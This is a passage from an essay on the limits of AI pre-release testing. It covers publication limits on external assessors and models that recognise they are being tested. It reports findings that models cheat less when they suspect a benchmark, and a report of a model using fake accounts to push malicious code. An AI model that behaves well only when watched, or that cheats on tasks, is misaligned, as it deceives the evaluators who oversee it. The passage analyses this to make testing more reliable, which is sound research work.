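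Assessors are mainly limited in what they can make public. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish. OpenAI's assessors publish independently, but the company can remove confidential information and ask for delays. Some redactions are necessary, since explaining in full how to get past a safeguard would help attackers. But readers can't tell whether a missing paragraph contained a trade secret or an embarrassing failure. Microsoft couldn't redact or delay the hostile Bing replies that thousands of people posted.

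Both arrangements are also voluntary, and an assessor who relies on a company's permission may be reluctant to offend it. Amodei wants the law to require embedded assessors, which would remove part of this problem. Even then, six people could investigate a suspicion thoroughly but wouldn't think of as many strange things to try as a million users would.

### When a model suspects a test

All these substitutes for public use rely heavily on tests, which are becoming harder to interpret. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test. If a model behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested, it could pass every test and still be unsafe.

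Researchers also need to know whether a model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. peralice tested this on a task that offered a tempting way to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version (57% without it and 53% with it). peralice calls these results very tentative, and they come from one rather artificial task.

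Anthropic's reviewers use tools that partly translate a model's internal calculations to check whether awareness of being tested affects its behavior. They judged that this awareness had shaped a real choice in 43% of the Mythos 5.2 conversations they audited, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that the company published almost nothing about how those choices changed, so readers can't tell whether the model would behave worse in real use.

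According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI both found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but they disagree on whether the reason was better training or the models' awareness that they were being tested.

The 96% figure is alarming only if the model suspects a test less often during real work. Suppose a model suspects it is being tested in 96% of tests, and that it cheats 7% of the time when it suspects a test and 34% of the time when it doesn't. It would then cheat in about 8% of tests. The table shows how often it would cheat in real use.

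| Share of real tasks in which the model suspects a test | Cheating in real use | Cheating in tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 8% |
| 50% | about 21% | 8% |
| 96% | 8% | 8% |

In the first row, the tests make the model look four times better than it is. In the last row, they are accurate because the model is equally suspicious in tests and in real use. Only evidence from real use can show which row applies, so test awareness makes that evidence more valuable.

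Models can also behave worse in tests than in real use. OpenAI researchers compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026, in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*). Just telling a model that it was in a test had no significant effect. Telling it the test's purpose improved its results a lot if the stated purpose was right, and made them much worse if it was wrong. Some models had apparently been guessing the wrong purpose and answering accordingly. A developer that looked only at its tests would have thought these models less safe than they were.

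OpenAI could make this comparison because it had records of real use. A restricted release to a few thousand people, rather than a billion, might have provided enough of them. Such a release would also limit the damage if the model behaved worse outside the laboratory. The users would have to be doing work they cared about, since people hired to try out a model tend to give it tasks that look like tests.

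Developers can also make tests more realistic. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists "deployment simulation" among the company's methods. One way to simulate deployment is to give a new model requests that people sent to an older one and see how it handles them. The new model should be less likely to recognise these as tests, because people wrote them for real purposes. But the method works only if the public was able to use the older model, and it misses requests that people would make only once they had the stronger one.
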